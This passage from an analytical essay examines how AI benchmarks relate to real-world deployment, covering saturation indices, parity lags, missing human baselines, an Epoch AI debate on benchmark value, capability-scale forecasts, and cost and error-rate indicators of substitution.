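| GPQA | November 2023 | September 2024 | 0.8 years |
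| GDPval | September 2025 | December 2025 | 0.2 years |

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, so nobody could have claimed parity on it earlier, whatever the models could do. If OpenAI had published it two years earlier, the claim might have come sooner, which would have lengthened every lag measured from it. The decline in the time from a benchmark's release to parity isn't universal. More than a year after the Remote Labor Index was released, the best published score on it is still 15.8%.

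A benchmark can also stop being useful without anyone reaching parity. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score too close together to tell apart. They measured this for 60 language benchmarks with an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means the top five models are indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks had secret questions.

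The count of 29 depends on how the standard error is calculated. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on 10,000 questions. The square-root rule treats these as 100 questions, which gives the benchmark an index of 0.78 and classes it as highly saturated. Using all 10,000 would make the index practically zero, because a two-point gap on so many questions is very unlikely to be chance. When the researchers switched to the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of five.

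Parity dates are also hard to predict from earlier scores. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 histories of record scores by shape. Of these, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. A forecaster who extended the trend in the last group just before the jump would have predicted parity much too late.

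Many benchmarks have no human score for a model to match. Half of picture-question benchmarks lacked a human baseline, and Kang and colleagues found another 28 whose reports gave one without saying how many people took part. Only one stated a time limit. On one benchmark that requires finding small details in large pictures, the published human score was 98.95%, but the team's own participants scored at most 60.6%, probably because they could not zoom in. A model that scored 80% could be reported as far below or far above human performance, depending on which figure its makers chose.

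### Epoch AI's case for benchmarks

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, takes a much more favourable view of benchmarks. On the group's podcast in 2026 he called the present a "golden age of benchmarking", because more capable models give benchmarks more to measure. He thinks a good score supports the modest conclusion that the model can do other tasks like those in the test, and that mistakes come from extending this conclusion to whole jobs.

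His colleague Tom Adamczewski, however, said GDPval had been unsuccessful as a leading indicator of automation, and that in 2020 he would have expected far larger economic effects from a model that could answer half of GPQA's questions. He suggested that long, messy work may be inherently hard to capture in a benchmark. Burnham replied that investors had read the scores as a sign of something big, and that growing revenue had broadly proved them right. That supports using benchmarks as a rough guide to the direction of change, but not to its timing.

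The two also discussed whether new benchmarks can keep up with improving models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that a question distinguishes between models only if its difficulty is close to what the best of them can do, since models that all pass or all fail a question can't be told apart by it. As models improve, fewer experts can write useful questions, and the questions cost more to write. Adamczewski accepted that costs would rise but expected the value of the answers to rise too. His own benchmark, MirrorCode, asks models to rebuild existing programs without seeing the code, so he can make it harder by choosing larger programs. Even so, models solved many of its early tasks before its release.

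Combining benchmarks gets around some of their short lives. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, provided other models link the tests together.

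On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The scale also tracked METR's time horizons closely, which let the team convert its forecast into working time. The forecast implied that by October 2028 the best models would complete half of the tasks that take a human expert 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This forecast is more useful than a parity date because it doesn't depend on one benchmark or one human score, but it doesn't predict when models with that capability will be deployed. Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that even if researchers could predict benchmark scores, the real-world effects would remain highly uncertain.

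Burnham's own list of priorities, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), partly supplies that missing step. It reports survey evidence that people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task, and suggests that a change in this would signal larger disruption to jobs. It also proposes benchmarks of AI research as a leading indicator of AI improving itself. This may be a more promising use of benchmarks than forecasting sales, because AI companies can apply a new research ability internally without waiting for customers or regulators.

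### Indicators closer to the work

Field trials measure whether AI helps people do their jobs, while benchmarks provide only indirect evidence of this. In METR's trial, AI slowed developers down, although both the developers and the experts had forecast large time savings. Trials are slow, and the tools may be out of date by the time one is finished. They also predict routine use poorly, since programmers kept adopting the tools anyway. Trials are most useful for forecasting whether a firm will get more work from the same staff.

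The cost of each accepted output combines accuracy with price. If an attempt costs m, checking it costs r, and a share a of attempts are good enough to use, each accepted output costs (m + r)/a. A firm that pays a person h to redo the failures should try AI first if

m + r < a × h

The projects in the Remote Labor Index had cost $633 on average, and Claude Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 15.8% of them. If the projects it passed were of average cost, using it would save money only if an attempt and the check of its work together cost less than $100. The agent could spend up to $150 on a project, so at that limit using it would lose money, even though some of its work was as good as a professional's. A lower price could make it worth using even if its score stayed the same.

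A product can spread despite a low success rate if checking its output takes little time compared with what a correct output saves. Liang and colleagues cite data showing that programmers accepted 23% to 29% of Copilot's suggestions, depending on the programming language. Suppose a suggestion takes two seconds to read and saves ten seconds when it is right. At an acceptance rate of 25%, it saves an average of 2.5 seconds for every two spent reading. A lawyer who needed an hour to check each AI draft would want a much higher success rate.

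The person who will use the work has to decide what counts as acceptable. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher forecasts when AI will complete several of his own tasks, and counts a task as done only if he would want to use the result in practice. This is only one person's judgement, but deployment depends on judgements of this kind.

Error rates in use are the most direct evidence of whether an AI system can replace a person. They showed how often chest X-ray tools in Danish hospitals raised false alarms and how safe Waymo's cars were. They can't predict a first product, because there are no errors to count until the system is deployed or at least piloted. But they are far more informative than a benchmark score for the later decision to remove the human reviewer.

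Revenue and usage measure past adoption, but they are still useful for forecasting because adoption tends to build gradually. A product with many users this year will probably have many next year. Revenue is harder to inflate than user counts, which can include people who merely scroll past an AI summary, but it can also come from trials that customers later abandon. A product's launch date is no better a starting point than a parity claim. Routine use came about two years after ChatGPT's launch, three years after Copilot's, and more than 18 years after the launch of the first free translation service on the web.

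A fall in human checking per item, such as the 44% drop in mammogram readings in the Swedish trial, is a better sign of approaching substitution than revenue or usage, because neither of those shows whether a person still checks the work. Hospitals, translation agencies and software firms could all track a similar figure, and it would start to fall well before anyone's job disappeared.
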